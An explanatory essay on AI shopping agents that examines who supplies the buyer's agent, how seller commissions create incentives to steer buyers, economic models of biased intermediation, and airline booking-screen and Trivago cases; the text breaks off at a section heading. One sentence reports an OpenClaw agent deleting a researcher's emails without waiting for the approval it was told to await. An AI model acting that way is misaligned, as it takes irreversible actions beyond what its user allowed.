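# Who builds the AI agent that bargains for the buyer

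## Who are the parties when one AI agent buys from another?

An AI shopping agent is a program that handles all or part of a purchase for a person. It can search for products, compare them, bargain over the price and pay. It runs on a large language model, as does a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the next message. An agent instead works through a series of steps towards a goal, using outside tools and databases with little human involvement, as Genasci Smith, Wu and King explain in *Designing Loyalty* (2026).

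Sellers also use agents to answer shoppers' questions, set prices, write listings or negotiate. When both sides use one, the two programs can settle a sale without the buyer and seller ever communicating. The most important of the other companies involved is the one that supplies the buyer's agent, because it often earns money from sellers, which makes it unclear whose interests the agent serves.

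Few purchases happen this way yet, though the number is rising fast. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites Bain & Company, a consultancy, as putting AI assistants at less than 1% of retailers' web traffic in November 2026. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud-screening company Forter, counts only online orders that an agent placed from start to finish. Shops in Forter's network received 197 times as many of these orders from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. That growth started from almost nothing, and Forter does not give the share of all orders. Much of the holiday coverage measures something else. For example, the 91% rise reported in Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) is in people who clicked a link in an AI service and then did their own shopping.

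### One pair of headphones

Suppose a buyer wants wireless headphones for a noisy train commute, will pay up to $200 and needs them by Friday. She is the principal, the person the agent acts for. The operator is the company that runs the agent for her. The model developer is the company that trained the agent's language model, and it may also be the operator. A platform, such as a marketplace or a search engine, connects her with the seller, who may have an agent too.

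The purchase starts with the buyer's request. She chooses the words, but the operator has already given the agent standing instructions that she does not see, and the developer's training affects whether the model takes "noisy train" to mean that she wants noise cancelling. Much can go wrong here even if nobody means harm. People cannot spell out everything they want, and the agent may misread what they do spell out, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) chapter on markets with AI agents. Both problems are common. In autumn 2026 Visa sent 22 agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, and that many agents did not know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

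When the agent then searches, the operator decides which shops and product feeds it can reach. Each platform decides whether to let the agent in and how to order its listings, which the sellers have written. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent that Meta, the parent company of Facebook, had launched less than two weeks earlier. Muse's users could not override the block through their instructions to the agent. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

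The agent narrows perhaps two hundred headphone models to a shortlist of three, or simply picks one. The operator's instructions and the developer's training together determine how it ranks them. The buyer can judge the headphones she sees, but Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that she may never see the options the agent passed over or how it reasoned. This stage would be a good place for a company to tilt the outcome.

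Most headphones sell at a posted price, but where the seller's agent does bargain, the buyer's agent has to stay within her $200 ceiling without revealing it. Meta describes its agent, Muse, as able to browse, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Classic bargaining models assume that people settle because their time is scarce. Shahidi and colleagues observe that software is limited by computing power instead, so an agent can keep many negotiations open at once and hold out for longer. The operator of the buyer's agent decides how much computing power to use to get her $15 off, and the seller faces the same decision about its own agent.

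Payment is the last step. The buyer approves the order or sets a limit in advance, and the operator's software enforces that decision. OpenAI's Wallet, unveiled in November 2026, lets agents pay through American Express, Visa and Mastercard within limits that the customer sets. According to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026), Meta has a second agent, Sentinel, to keep Muse from doing things online that its user has not approved. These controls guard against overspending and unauthorised orders, but an agent can still choose badly within a $200 limit, for example by picking a $179 pair for the wrong reason.

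### When the helper has another paymaster

Economists call the buyer's situation a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another to act for it but cannot fully watch or control what the other does, and the two want somewhat different things. This creates a conflict of interest, in which the helper or the helper's employer would gain from a choice that is worse for the principal, whether or not anyone acts on it.

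Suppose two pairs of headphones meet the buyer's request. One costs $149 and earns the operator nothing. The other costs $179, and its maker pays the operator a commission of 8%, or $14.32. A commission is any payment from a seller to the operator that depends on a click, a recommendation or a sale. If the agent picks the $179 pair because of the commission, it is steering, which means moving the buyer towards an option because it pays the operator more, not because it suits her better. But if that pair has much better noise cancelling and she would gladly pay the extra $30 for it, the choice is loyal, even though the operator still collects its commission. Loyalty means choosing as the buyer would want, given her goals and the available options, whatever the operator earns. The agent may also have misread the battery life, in which case it has blundered, as many did in Visa's test. The buyer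 can't tell from the receipt which of these happened.

A human broker who gives advice usually also has a stake in the fee. Shahidi and colleagues note that AI agents, unlike human ones, get no satisfaction from money, so the buyer cannot motivate the software with a bonus and a seller cannot bribe it in the ordinary sense. Money instead influences the company that trains, configures and updates the agent. That company gives the agent instructions before the buyer does and can revise them at any time. It can change how the agent chooses for every user with one update, while a brokerage that wanted different advice from its staff would have to persuade or retrain them.

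In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for outside parties that could influence a user's agent, such as model providers and advertisers. Users will rarely have programmed the agent that acts for them, and makers of closed commercial models typically restrict access to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. An ordinary user can therefore control the agent through little more than the wording of her request. A more skilled user with her own data and computing power can customise a system and depend somewhat less on the model's maker. Stocker and Lehr describe how outside parties could influence an agent but do not measure how much they do.

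The buyer's agent often comes from two companies, a developer that trains the model and an operator that adapts it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish firms that train their own models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from firms that adapt someone else's, such as Sierra and Decagon. Meta does both jobs for Muse, which runs on Meta's own Muse Spark model. When the jobs are separate, a bias towards certain sellers could come from the developer's training or the operator's configuration, and the buyer has little way to tell which.

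### Five kinds of supplier

How strong the temptation is depends on how the supplier makes its living.

| Who supplies the buyer's agent | Example, late 2026 | How the supplier earns money |
|---|---|---|
| The seller | Home Depot's Magic Apron | Profit on the goods it sells |
| The marketplace | Amazon's Alexa for Shopping | Its own sales, other sellers' fees, advertising |
| A general assistant that relies on ads or commissions | Meta's Muse | Transaction fees and subscriptions (planned) |
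| An independent agent that the user pays for | Hypothetical: an agent on an Anthropic model that shops at both Walmart and Amazon | A subscription, a charge per use, or both |
| Software that the user runs | OpenClaw, Hermes Agent | Nothing from the purchase; the code is open source and the user bears the running costs |

The seller's interest is at least obvious. Nobody expects Magic Apron, which Home Depot extended to all its stores in August 2026, to recommend a rival's products. Retailers have reason to like such assistants. Walmart has said that users of its assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more per order than the average customer, according to Wahba. That may be because Sparky gets people to buy more, or because people with bigger orders are more likely to use it. Amazon's interest is less obvious, because Alexa for Shopping chooses among Amazon's own goods, other sellers' goods and advertisers'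 goods.

Muse is harder to classify because its business model is still taking shape. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants it to earn money sooner through transaction fees and subscriptions, as Sunny K S reports in *Meta's Muse AI*. A subscription would make the user the customer, but a transaction fee paid by the merchant would be a commission, so Meta would gain more from some of Muse's choices than from others. Meta has also promised to keep Muse's conversations away from advertising, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, but that promise covers data and would not stop a merchant's fee from influencing which headphones Muse picks.

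The independent agent in the table is an illustration from Shahidi and colleagues, not a product on sale. They list ways to charge for one, including a subscription with a further fee per request. But they also note that if extra computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements, agents may instead be free to use and funded by advertising, like search engines and social media, or bundled with a phone or a delivery service.

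OpenClaw, released in November 2025, eliminates the operator's commission because the user runs the software herself. Running it herself doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow her instructions, however. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that a security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted them without waiting. The model developer is usually still involved, because few consumers will ever train their own model.

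### Brought by the buyer or lent by the shop

Shahidi and colleagues classify agents more simply, by who has custody of the agent during the transaction. A "bring-your-own" agent carries the buyer's instructions and data from site to site, and the shop sees only what the agent shares. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform hosting the sale, which lends it to the buyer for the visit, as a bowling alley lends shoes.

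An agent lent by the platform is convenient because it needs no setup, and it may well work better within that one store because it can use data and tools that the platform keeps from outsiders. But the buyer cannot take it elsewhere, it may ignore what other stores offer, and the platform can use it to favour its own products. An agent that the buyer brings can compare Walmart with Amazon and remember her preferences in both, but she has to pay for it and maintain it, and she depends on the stores to let it in. When a buyer brings her own agent, the platform saves computing costs and avoids some liability, but it loses information about her and the chance to steer her.

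The chapter's authors foresaw that platforms might refuse direct access and make buyers use the platform's preferred agent. Amazon's block on Muse is half of that. Asked which model will prevail, Peyman Shahidi told LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, that "both worlds are technically feasible" and that firms and regulators will decide by what access they grant and protect. (One of Shahidi's co-authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, as the chapter discloses; the views are the authors' own.)

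Agents supplied by a seller or a marketplace are like rented bowling shoes, while OpenClaw is clearly the buyer's own. Muse is harder to classify. To Amazon, it is an agent that the customer brought, but Meta built it, runs it and hopes to collect fees through it. The chapter describes brought agents as "user-controlled" and credits them with strong alignment with the user, which fits software on the buyer's own machine much better than it fits Muse. Bringing an agent prevents the shop from controlling it, but another company may still control it.

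### How the programs connect

The industry has written common rules, or protocols, for exchanging data between a visiting agent and a shop's systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, lets a model use outside data and tools, such as a store's catalogue. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different makers exchange messages, so a buyer's agent and a seller's agent could bargain through it. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), also from Google, covers the sale itself. Handa and Gupta (2026), in *Under the Hood*, present it as a common language for consumer apps, businesses and payment providers. Retailers can use it to put a checkout button on their listings in Gemini and in the AI Mode of Google Search, and Google says they remain the seller of record. UCP's *Universal Commerce* page promises businesses "full ownership of customer relationships".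 None of these protocols requires an agent to be loyal to the buyer. Genasci Smith and colleagues make this point about MCP and A2A, which their makers designed to connect systems, not to govern what happens once they connect. The same is true of UCP, which standardises the messages that carry an order. Those messages can be valid even if the agent has steered its user to the wrong headphones.

Most agents that buy do not use a commerce protocol. In the week of November 23, 2026, 80% of the agent orders on Forter's network went through the store's ordinary web pages, where the agent adds to the cart and fills in the forms as a person would, up from 15% in early September. Much of the change came with Muse, which shops through store pages and by late November placed 53% of all agent orders on the network. A commerce protocol that required loyalty would therefore have applied to only one agent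 order in five.

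## Why would a buyer's agent favour the seller?

A commission gives the operator a reason to steer the buyer, but she may find out and shop elsewhere. The operator would then lose its future earnings from her.

### When steering pays

In this example, which uses invented figures, two pairs of headphones would suit the buyer equally well. One costs $100, and its maker pays the operator a 2% commission, or $2. The other costs $120, and its maker pays 8%, or $9.60. V is the future profit the operator expects from keeping this buyer, and q is the chance that she notices being steered to the $120 pair and leaves because of it.

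If the agent picks the cheaper pair, the operator earns $2 now and keeps a customer worth V. If it picks the dearer pair, the operator earns $9.60 now but keeps her only with probability 1 − q. Steering is the better bet when

$9.60 + (1 − q)V > $2 + V

which simplifies to $7.60 > qV. In general, steering pays when the extra commission exceeds q times V.

With V at $60, steering is profitable whenever q is below about 13%, so the operator could lose one steered buyer in eight and still come out slightly ahead. The buyer loses $20, but the operator gains only $7.60. The other $12.40 goes to the sellers' side, because the maker of the more expensive pair keeps $110.40 after commission, while the maker of the cheaper pair would have kept $98. This is a wasteful way to pay for an agent, because both the buyer and the operator would be better off if she gave it $10 for an honest pick. To make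 that deal, she would have to know about the commission and be able to check that the operator picked honestly.

*The Market for Online Influence* describes the same trade-off among social media influencers. Extra endorsements bring them more income but reduce their followers' engagement, which lowers what marketers will pay them.

The condition is crude because it leaves out fines and scruples and treats each buyer's departure as a separate event. But every user gets the same update, so one journalist's test could expose the steering to all of them at once. A company that could not survive losing so many users together will be more careful than the average suggests. On the other hand, steering can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an operator tries two versions of its agent for a month and keeps the one that earns more. Commissions arrive within the month, but most lost customers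 leave later, so the test favours the version that steers.

### Rare purchases, hidden quality and locked-in users

The break-even chance of losing the buyer depends heavily on how much she is worth. With the same $7.60 at stake:

| Buyer (illustrative) | V | Steering pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the agent once or twice | $15 | 51% |
| Shops with it now and then | $60 | 13% |
| Does most of her shopping through it | $300 | 2.5% |

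Someone who buys a mattress through a specialist agent may not use that agent again for ten years. If V falls below $7.60, steering pays even when she is certain to notice. She probably won't notice, because she has bought few other mattresses to compare this one with.

The maker of a general assistant has more to lose, because the person who buys headphones through it also buys groceries and flights. That protects her only if a bad deal on headphones would make her give up the assistant for everything else. De Cornière and Taylor (2019) point out in *A Model of Biased Intermediation* that Google gains from bias in only a few of the markets it serves, such as maps and shopping. Users may therefore keep following its recommendations even if they know a few are biased, because the advice is still good on average.

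Hidden quality lowers q. The buyer can discover a $20 price difference with a quick search. If the agent picks a pair with a battery that fades after 18 months, she finds out late and may blame the maker. Telling her about the commission may not help much. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012) warn at the start of *How (not) to Pay for Advice* that customers may go on believing a mortgage broker puts their interests first even after the broker discloses the conflict of interest.

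Lock-in lowers q, which is the chance that a user notices the steering multiplied by the chance that she then leaves. Suppose 40% of buyers notice, but only one in ten of those leaves, because the agent came with their phone and holds their sizes, card details and order history. Then q is 4%. Lock-in also raises V, because users stay longer, but even if V doubles to $120, the break-even q is about 6%, so steering is still profitable.

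### When sellers choose what to pay

The discussion so far has treated commissions as fixed. But sellers set both their prices and the commissions they offer, so a fuller account has to explain what they would choose. Economists have built several models of this, mostly with financial advisers, doctors, shops and websites in mind.

In the model of Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, two sellers compete for an adviser's recommendation. The customer cannot tell which product suits her and would buy neither without advice. The adviser has a better idea, earns a commission on whichever she buys, and loses an amount w if it turns out to be the wrong one. That loss could be a fine, a troubled conscience or future business. The adviser recommends product A whenever

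f<sub>A</sub> − f<sub>B</sub> ≥ (1 − 2p)w

where f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>B</sub> are the two commissions and p is the adviser's estimate of the chance that A is the better match. The term 1 − 2p is how much likelier A is than B to be the wrong choice, so the right-hand side does the job of qV. Put in the headphone figures, with a commission gap of $7.60 and w at $60. An adviser who thinks A has a 45% chance of being the better match will recommend it anyway, because the extra risk costs only $6. At 40% the risk costs $12, and the adviser recommends B.

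If both sellers have the same costs, they have the same reason to raise their commissions, so their offers match and the advice is balanced. This holds even if the adviser hardly cares about the customer, although both commissions are then higher. If one seller has lower costs, it earns more on each sale, so it offers a larger commission and gets more recommendations.

In one version of the model, w is the future commissions that the adviser would forfeit by losing a licence or a reputation. An adviser who expects large future commissions is therefore more careful now. The same could be true of an operator, so part of the V that protects today's buyer may be money from sellers.

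Armstrong and Zhou (2011), in *Paying for prominence*, reach a gloomier result. In their model, a salesman promotes the product with the highest commission, which steers ignorant customers towards the more expensive one. A seller that charges more has more to share with the salesman, so a high commission can come from a high price as well as from low costs. In the headphones example, the $120 pair is no better than the other pair, but its maker can pay a higher commission.

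An operator that earns no commission can still have a stake if it owns one of the sellers. De Cornière and Taylor study a market where some buyers are well informed and choose for themselves, while the rest rely on an intermediary that belongs to one of two sellers. The intermediary steers the people who were close to indifferent anyway. How much harm this does depends on how the sellers compete. If they compete on price, the favoured seller charges more because it can count on steered buyers, while its rival has to charge less. The intermediary then sends people to the worse deal, and buyers as a group always lose.

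Buyers can sometimes gain from an agent's favouritism if the sellers compete on quality, as free, advertising-funded map services do. A larger audience makes it worthwhile for the favoured seller to improve its product, and the improvement may outweigh the harm of sending some people to a service that suits them less. This happens only if quality is cheap to improve and a poor match does little harm. The same justification doesn't apply to an agent choosing between shops that stock the same headphones, because the shops differ mainly in price.

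de Cornière and Taylor also ask what happens if buyers know about the bias. When they are unaware of it, the intermediary steers as many of them as it can. When they can see how large it is and the sellers compete on price, the intermediary has to hold back, because buyers would otherwise do better to ignore its advice. Some bias survives, since slightly biased advice is still more useful than none. The disfavoured seller can't buy its way out, either. The two sellers' combined profit rises with bias, so the loser could not afford to pay the intermediary enough to stop.

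Even a seller with no rivals may give bad advice. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, study a monopolist that makes personalised recommendations for a product people can judge only by using it. They find that, under some conditions, the monopolist recommends purchases that reduce welfare.

### Taking the buyer the long way round

Supermarkets put bread and milk at the back so that shoppers walk past everything else. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models this kind of steering, in which the buyer may get what she wanted, but only after visiting something else. Each shopper prefers one of two stores but doesn't know which. The intermediary knows, and chooses how often to send shoppers to their favourite first. Every visit takes the shopper's time and earns the intermediary money.

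Diverting shoppers brings extra store visits from those who stay, but it drives away those who most dislike wasting time. The incentive to divert is strongest when the store that shoppers want less pays the intermediary more. Hagiu and Jullien give the example of fashion magazines, which people buy for the articles but which depend on advertising revenue. Their tables of contents are notoriously hard to find. Charging shoppers an entry fee generally reduces diversion but does not end it.

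Hagiu and Jullien's model assumes that the intermediary announces how reliable its directions are and sticks to that, an assumption that matters a great deal for AI agents. They show that if shoppers couldn't observe the reliability, the intermediary would always gain by diverting more of them once they had come. Shoppers would expect this, and the directions could not stay better than a coin toss. Repeat customers who learn from experience might change that, but Hagiu and Jullien leave that case for later work.

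The model needs some adjusting for an agent that searches shops itself, because a wasted visit to a shop's website takes little of the user's time. The agent would more likely divert her by putting options that sellers paid to promote at the top of her shortlist, or by ordering the wrong headphones.

### Does competition between operators help?

Competition between agents doesn't necessarily stop steering, because it moves the two parts of qV in opposite directions. Users can switch agents more easily, so q rises. V falls, because each operator makes less from a user and she may soon leave for some other reason. Suppose that an operator with no close rival has a q of 15% and a V of $60. Steering would gain it $7.60 but lose it $9 on average, so it doesn't pay. If rivals then raise q to 25% and cut V to $24, the average loss falls to $6 and steering pays. Inderst and Ottaviani make a related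 point about advisers, who may give today's commission more weight when they expect competition to intensify.

Whether an agent favours the seller depends largely on whether operators compete for shoppers or for stores. Hagiu and Jullien describe two extreme cases. In the first, every store works with both of two nearly identical intermediaries, and each shopper uses only one. The intermediaries then compete for shoppers, and diversion disappears. In the second, each store signs up with a single intermediary, while shoppers use both at no cost. The intermediaries then compete for stores, and they may divert shoppers even more than a monopolist would. A market where most stores admit every agent and most people settle on one would be close to the first case. Exclusive deals with stores would move it towards the second, and blocks like Amazon's on Muse might do the same.

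*Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) presents a later model in which a new rival reduces diversion when the two platforms are close substitutes. When they are moderately different, the rival can increase diversion, because users are harder to win and each platform may prefer to earn more from the users it has. If the platforms are very different, each behaves like a local monopoly and the rival does not affect diversion.

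In this model, people see how much each platform diverts them before they choose one. Buyers can rarely see how much an AI agent steers them. If they can't, an operator that steers less gives up commissions without attracting more users, however many rivals it has.

### The case for letting sellers pay

Commissions can pay for an agent that would otherwise charge its users. At a uniform 2% commission, someone who spends $2,000 a year through an agent brings in $40 and never has to decide whether a subscription is worth it. This matters most for people who shop little, because they would get the least from a fixed fee.

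Equal payments also remove much of the temptation to steer, but equal percentages still favour the more expensive product. If both headphone makers pay 5%, the operator earns $5 on the cheaper pair and $6 on the other. With V at $60, that extra dollar makes steering profitable only when q is below 1.7%, compared with 13% before. A flat $5 per sale would eliminate the difference. But the operator would still gain by recommending a shop that pays over one that doesn't, and by recommending a purchase when the buyer's old headphones are fine. Inderst and Ottaviani's main model doesn't address that last problem because it assumes that the adviser always prefers a sale.

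A more ambitious defence is that commissions help the more efficient seller win. In Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, an article about the Inderst and Ottaviani model, Ottaviani says that competition through commissions "adds efficiency". A seller with lower costs can pay a higher commission, so advice influenced by commissions sends more customers to the firm that uses fewer resources. When the adviser cares a lot about giving suitable advice, the efficient seller still gets too few customers, and forcing advisers to disclose their commissions makes that worse. When the adviser cares little, hidden commissions send the efficient seller too many customers, and disclosure helps.

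This is a real result, but the efficiency gain, which comes from lower costs, goes to the sellers and the adviser rather than the buyer, because sellers in the model charge the most the customer would pay given the advice. The case for disclosure also depends on customers being able to work out from the commissions how far to trust the advice, which is a lot to expect of someone buying headphones.

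The defence is stronger when sellers differ in quality. In *Prominence and consumer search*, Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou consider a market where every shopper looks at one prominent firm first. If the firms differ in quality, the best one has the most to gain from being prominent, and consumers benefit when it is. If they don't differ, making a firm prominent typically leaves consumers worse off, even though that firm charges less than its rivals.

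Janssen and Williams (2024), in *Influencing search*, find that an influencer can leave followers better off despite taking the seller's money. Her followers learn what the product is worth to them when they inspect it, and they keep searching if it disappoints. A seller therefore pays her a commission, and she has a reason to recommend products people will want. Honesty is harder to sustain when several influencers compete. The buyer's inspection is still a check on an AI agent that presents three pairs of headphones to look at, but not on one that completes the purchase itself, unless returns are easy.

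A small commission may even lower prices. *Capping Commissions in the Presence of Price Competition* (Schuler, 2020) finds that allowing small commissions, rather than banning them completely, makes intermediaries wary of recommending expensive products. An adviser who is paid only when the customer buys has a reason to avoid a price that might put her off. In Hagiu and Jullien's model of search, some diversion can also push stores to cut their prices or keep smaller stores in the market, and either effect might make up for the wasted time.

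So the defence is strongest where buyers can inspect what they are getting and where the seller that pays most can do so because its costs are low or its quality is high. It is weak where the seller funds the payment by charging a higher price. Home buyers' brokers seem to have favoured homes that paid them more, regardless of the house. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (2018) reports that homes in eastern Massachusetts offering these brokers lower commissions were 5% less likely to sell.

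### Buyers who never use the agent

Commissions can raise prices even when they don't bias the advice. *Intermediation and Steering* (Teh and Wright, 2022) models sellers who compete in both prices and commissions for an intermediary's recommendation. De Cornière and Taylor note that in an earlier version, the sellers end up offering equal commissions, which leaves the advice unbiased, but they pass the cost on to consumers. Prices rise as more sellers compete, whereas competition normally lowers them. Consumers gain from the intermediary only if their own search costs would have been high enough.

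The cost can also fall on people who shop for themselves. *Price Coherence and Excessive Intermediation* (Edelman and Wright, 2015) examines markets where a seller must charge the same price whether or not the buyer comes through an intermediary. It finds that retail prices rise and that too many people use the intermediary. Edelman and Wright's plainer account of the same work, *Price Coherence*, gives the examples of airlines, which paid about $3 per flight segment on bookings through online travel agents, and shops, which paid about 3% on card purchases.

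Suppose a shop needs to keep $100 on average from each pair of headphones, and half its orders come through an agent that takes 8%. If the shop could set two prices, it would charge $100 to people who buy directly and $108.70 to people who send the agent. With one price for everybody, it has to charge $104.17. The direct buyer pays $4.17 towards a service she doesn't use, and the agent's users pay $4.53 less than their orders cost the shop. If the agent's share of orders grows to 90%, the single price rises to $107.76. (The example assumes that the shop passes on the whole commission and sells as many pairs as before.)

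An intermediary can require equal prices in its contracts, but AI agents may not need such a rule. Most of their orders go through the shop's ordinary web pages, where an agent sees the same price as everyone else. If the shop owes a commission on such an order and can't tell the agent's users from other customers before checkout, it has to recover the commission from all its customers.

The burden may also fall unevenly on sellers. In a model by Ilango, where sellers bid for position and pay per click, the less prominent seller passes more of its advertising cost on to buyers through its price. That puts it at a further disadvantage and weakens competition.

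Shoppers also have little reason to seek out the agent with the lowest commission, since somebody else appears to be paying it. Edelman and Wright expect them to choose whichever intermediary offers the best rebate or service at the sellers' expense, and conclude that competition between intermediaries doesn't fix the problem. A Berlin School of Economics summary of Ronayne's research on comparison sites also reports that consumers ignore commissions, but it recommends policies that get the sites to compete by offering consumers money directly. For an AI agent, that remedy could make steering worse. Hagiu and Jullien find that a platform that pays people to use it has a stronger incentive to divert them than a free one.

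## What happened when sellers paid for comparison sites and airline booking screens?

The models show when steering buyers would be profitable, but not how often it happens or how much it costs them. The travel industry has the longest record of both. Airlines built the screens on which travel agents searched for flights, and booking sites pay hotel comparison sites for clicks.

### The airlines' own screens

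In the mid-1970s American Airlines and United Airlines began putting computer terminals in travel agents' offices. The industry had discussed a shared system, but American and United left the project to build their own, according to *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990). American's was Sabre and United's was Apollo. Both also listed rivals' flights, because no airline flies everywhere and a terminal showing only its owner's flights would have been of little use. By 1985 agencies using Sabre accounted for 43% of US agency revenue and those using Apollo for 27%, according to *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court on the regulation of these systems.

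Travel agents paid to subscribe to a booking system owned by an airline, and other airlines paid a fee for each booking. United expected these fees to bring in about twice as much as the agents' subscriptions, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. An airline that refused to pay would have lost the business of every agency on that system. So sellers supplied most of the money behind the travel agent's main tool.

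An owner could bias the display by adding a hidden term to the ranking. In a hypothetical example from the Seventh Circuit, a customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at about noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00, and United has an identical one at 12:25. If Apollo adds a 30-minute penalty to rivals' departures, Frontier's flight is ranked as if it left at 12:30, below United's. The true times still appear, so an alert travel agent would see that Frontier's flight fits better. But the screen showed only eight flights, and penalties like this could push a good one onto the next screen, which the agent had to press a button to see.

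American studied the effect in 1982. Travel agents chose the flight on the first line more than half the time, and 92% of the time they chose one from the first screen. Robert Crandall, American's president, made no secret of the purpose, telling Congress in 1983 that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'être" for creating the system. (The European Commission later objected to Google's similar treatment of its own shopping service.)

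Travel agents had good reason to keep their customers happy, but they worked under time pressure, and their customers rarely had a chance to notice when they were steered to a worse flight. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) points out that a traveller who learned of a better flight might assume it had been full. This kept q, the chance of losing a steered customer, low even though a professional was reading the screen for the buyer.

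### What the bias was worth

A 1983 analysis for United put the extra revenue from equipping a travel agency with Apollo, instead of another airline's system, at 13%. United and a consulting firm working for 11 of its rivals drew very different totals from that figure, which GAO compared:

| | Rivals' consultants | United |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue from agencies using Apollo | 13% | About half that; the rest was business kept from a rival's system |
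| Share of the extra revenue that was profit | 40% | 10% |
| How much survived the 1984 rules | Half | None |
| Total profit from Apollo | Over $500 million, 1978–90 | Just over $40 million, 1978–84 |

GAO agreed with United that the consultants had counted some revenue twice, but it thought the data were too poor to make its own estimate. Both totals also measure more than bias, because agents may have got used to the airline whose terminal they worked on, which GAO calls a "halo effect". But even United's figure means that an agency's choice of terminal noticeably changed which airline its customers flew.

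### The 1984 rules and how carriers adapted

The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US airline regulator, banned biased displays in rules that took effect in November 1984. Owners of booking systems also had to charge all airlines the same booking fees and share the data their systems generated. By 2004, a system could choose its own ranking criteria but could not use an airline's identity to select or order flights, and it had to apply the criteria consistently in every market. A travel agency could still bias the displays its own staff used, because the regulators expected competition between agencies to keep their advice honest.

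The rules required uniform fees, and United and American first responded by setting theirs high. GAO reports that some airlines' fees rose by more than 250% at United's Apollo and at least 500% at American's Sabre, although other airlines' fees fell.

Ranking criteria that named no airline could still favour one. In the 1990s Apollo, by then owned by several airlines, ranked connecting flights above flights that made one stop without a change of plane. This helped big carriers with hubs, such as United, and hurt Alaska Airlines. On the route from Seattle to Burbank, Apollo could list Alaska's flight well below connections that left up to an hour earlier and landed later. Alaska estimated its loss at $15 million a year. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) added display requirements, including at least one display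 that did not automatically rank connections on a single airline above connections between two.

An airline could also try to manipulate the data used to rank its flights. *Delta Claims Bias in American's Booking System* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reports that Delta accused American of publishing shorter flight times than it expected to achieve, because Sabre ranked shorter flights higher. American denied it. Delta calculated that American would gain $120 million a year if the scheme diverted one $200 round trip a month on each of about 50,000 terminals. The calculation shows that a little diversion could bring in a lot of money, but Delta had not measured any actual diversion.

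Even when rankings were neutral, an airline that owned a booking system still had an advantage. GAO later found that the owner's flights might be easier and more reliable to book through its system than other airlines' flights. United and American thought these differences hardly affected bookings.

### Why the rules went, and what came back

By 2004 the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, which removed the original reason for the rules. The online share of bookings had also grown, from 7% in 1999 to 30% in 2002, according to GAO's *Impact of Changes in the Airline Ticket Distribution Industry* (2003). The Department of Transportation let most of the rules expire in January 2004 and the ban on display bias that July.

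The department did not believe independent systems would be neutral. Several of these systems had argued that they should be free to sell better positions, and the department reasoned that airlines would pay only if bias worked. It expected travel agents and passengers would soon find it easy enough to check elsewhere, but the evidence for this was thin. In a 2001 survey, only 13% of travel agents with internet access often used it to look for lower fares.

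In February 2011 American took the opposite side, suing Travelport, another company that ran booking systems, over display bias, PhocusWire reported. The Department of Transportation's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) then brought back a weaker ban, which was still in force in July 2026. It allows a system to favour an airline as long as the system discloses the bias.

### Trivago's top offer

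Trivago compares what different booking sites charge for the same hotel, and a booking site pays it a fee whenever a user clicks on that site's offer. In Australia, Trivago advertised itself as a quick way to find the cheapest rate. But its ranking algorithm gave significant weight to the fee per click, according to *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates* by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which took the company to court. A booking site could therefore win the top position with a higher fee instead of a lower price. If the fee fell below a threshold, Trivago left the offer out, even from the "More deals" section, according to Consumer NZ's *Trivago's price tactics breach fair trading laws*.

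The Federal Court ruled against Trivago in January 2020 and imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million in April 2022. YourLifeChoices' *Trivago fined $45 million for misleading customers on hotel pricing claims* quotes the judge's finding that a more expensive offer held the top position in 66.8% of listings. Nearly 93% of clicks went to the top position. Between December 2016 and September 2019, users clicked about 57 million times on a top offer that was not the cheapest for that hotel.

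The more expensive offer was not always worse, since it might have included breakfast or free cancellation. But Trivago had promised cheap rates, and the judge found that its conduct was intentional and cost users about A$30 million. The New Daily (2022) reports that the penalty was many times Trivago's profit from the conduct. Trivago must therefore have earned much less from steering users than they lost, and the intermediary in the headphones example also earned less than buyers lost.

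Trivago told users something about how it ranked offers, but the court objected that it did not sufficiently disclose the role of the fees sellers paid, according to the ACCC's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*. A disclosure somewhere on the page does little to help a user who has already clicked the top offer.

### Do comparison sites lower prices?

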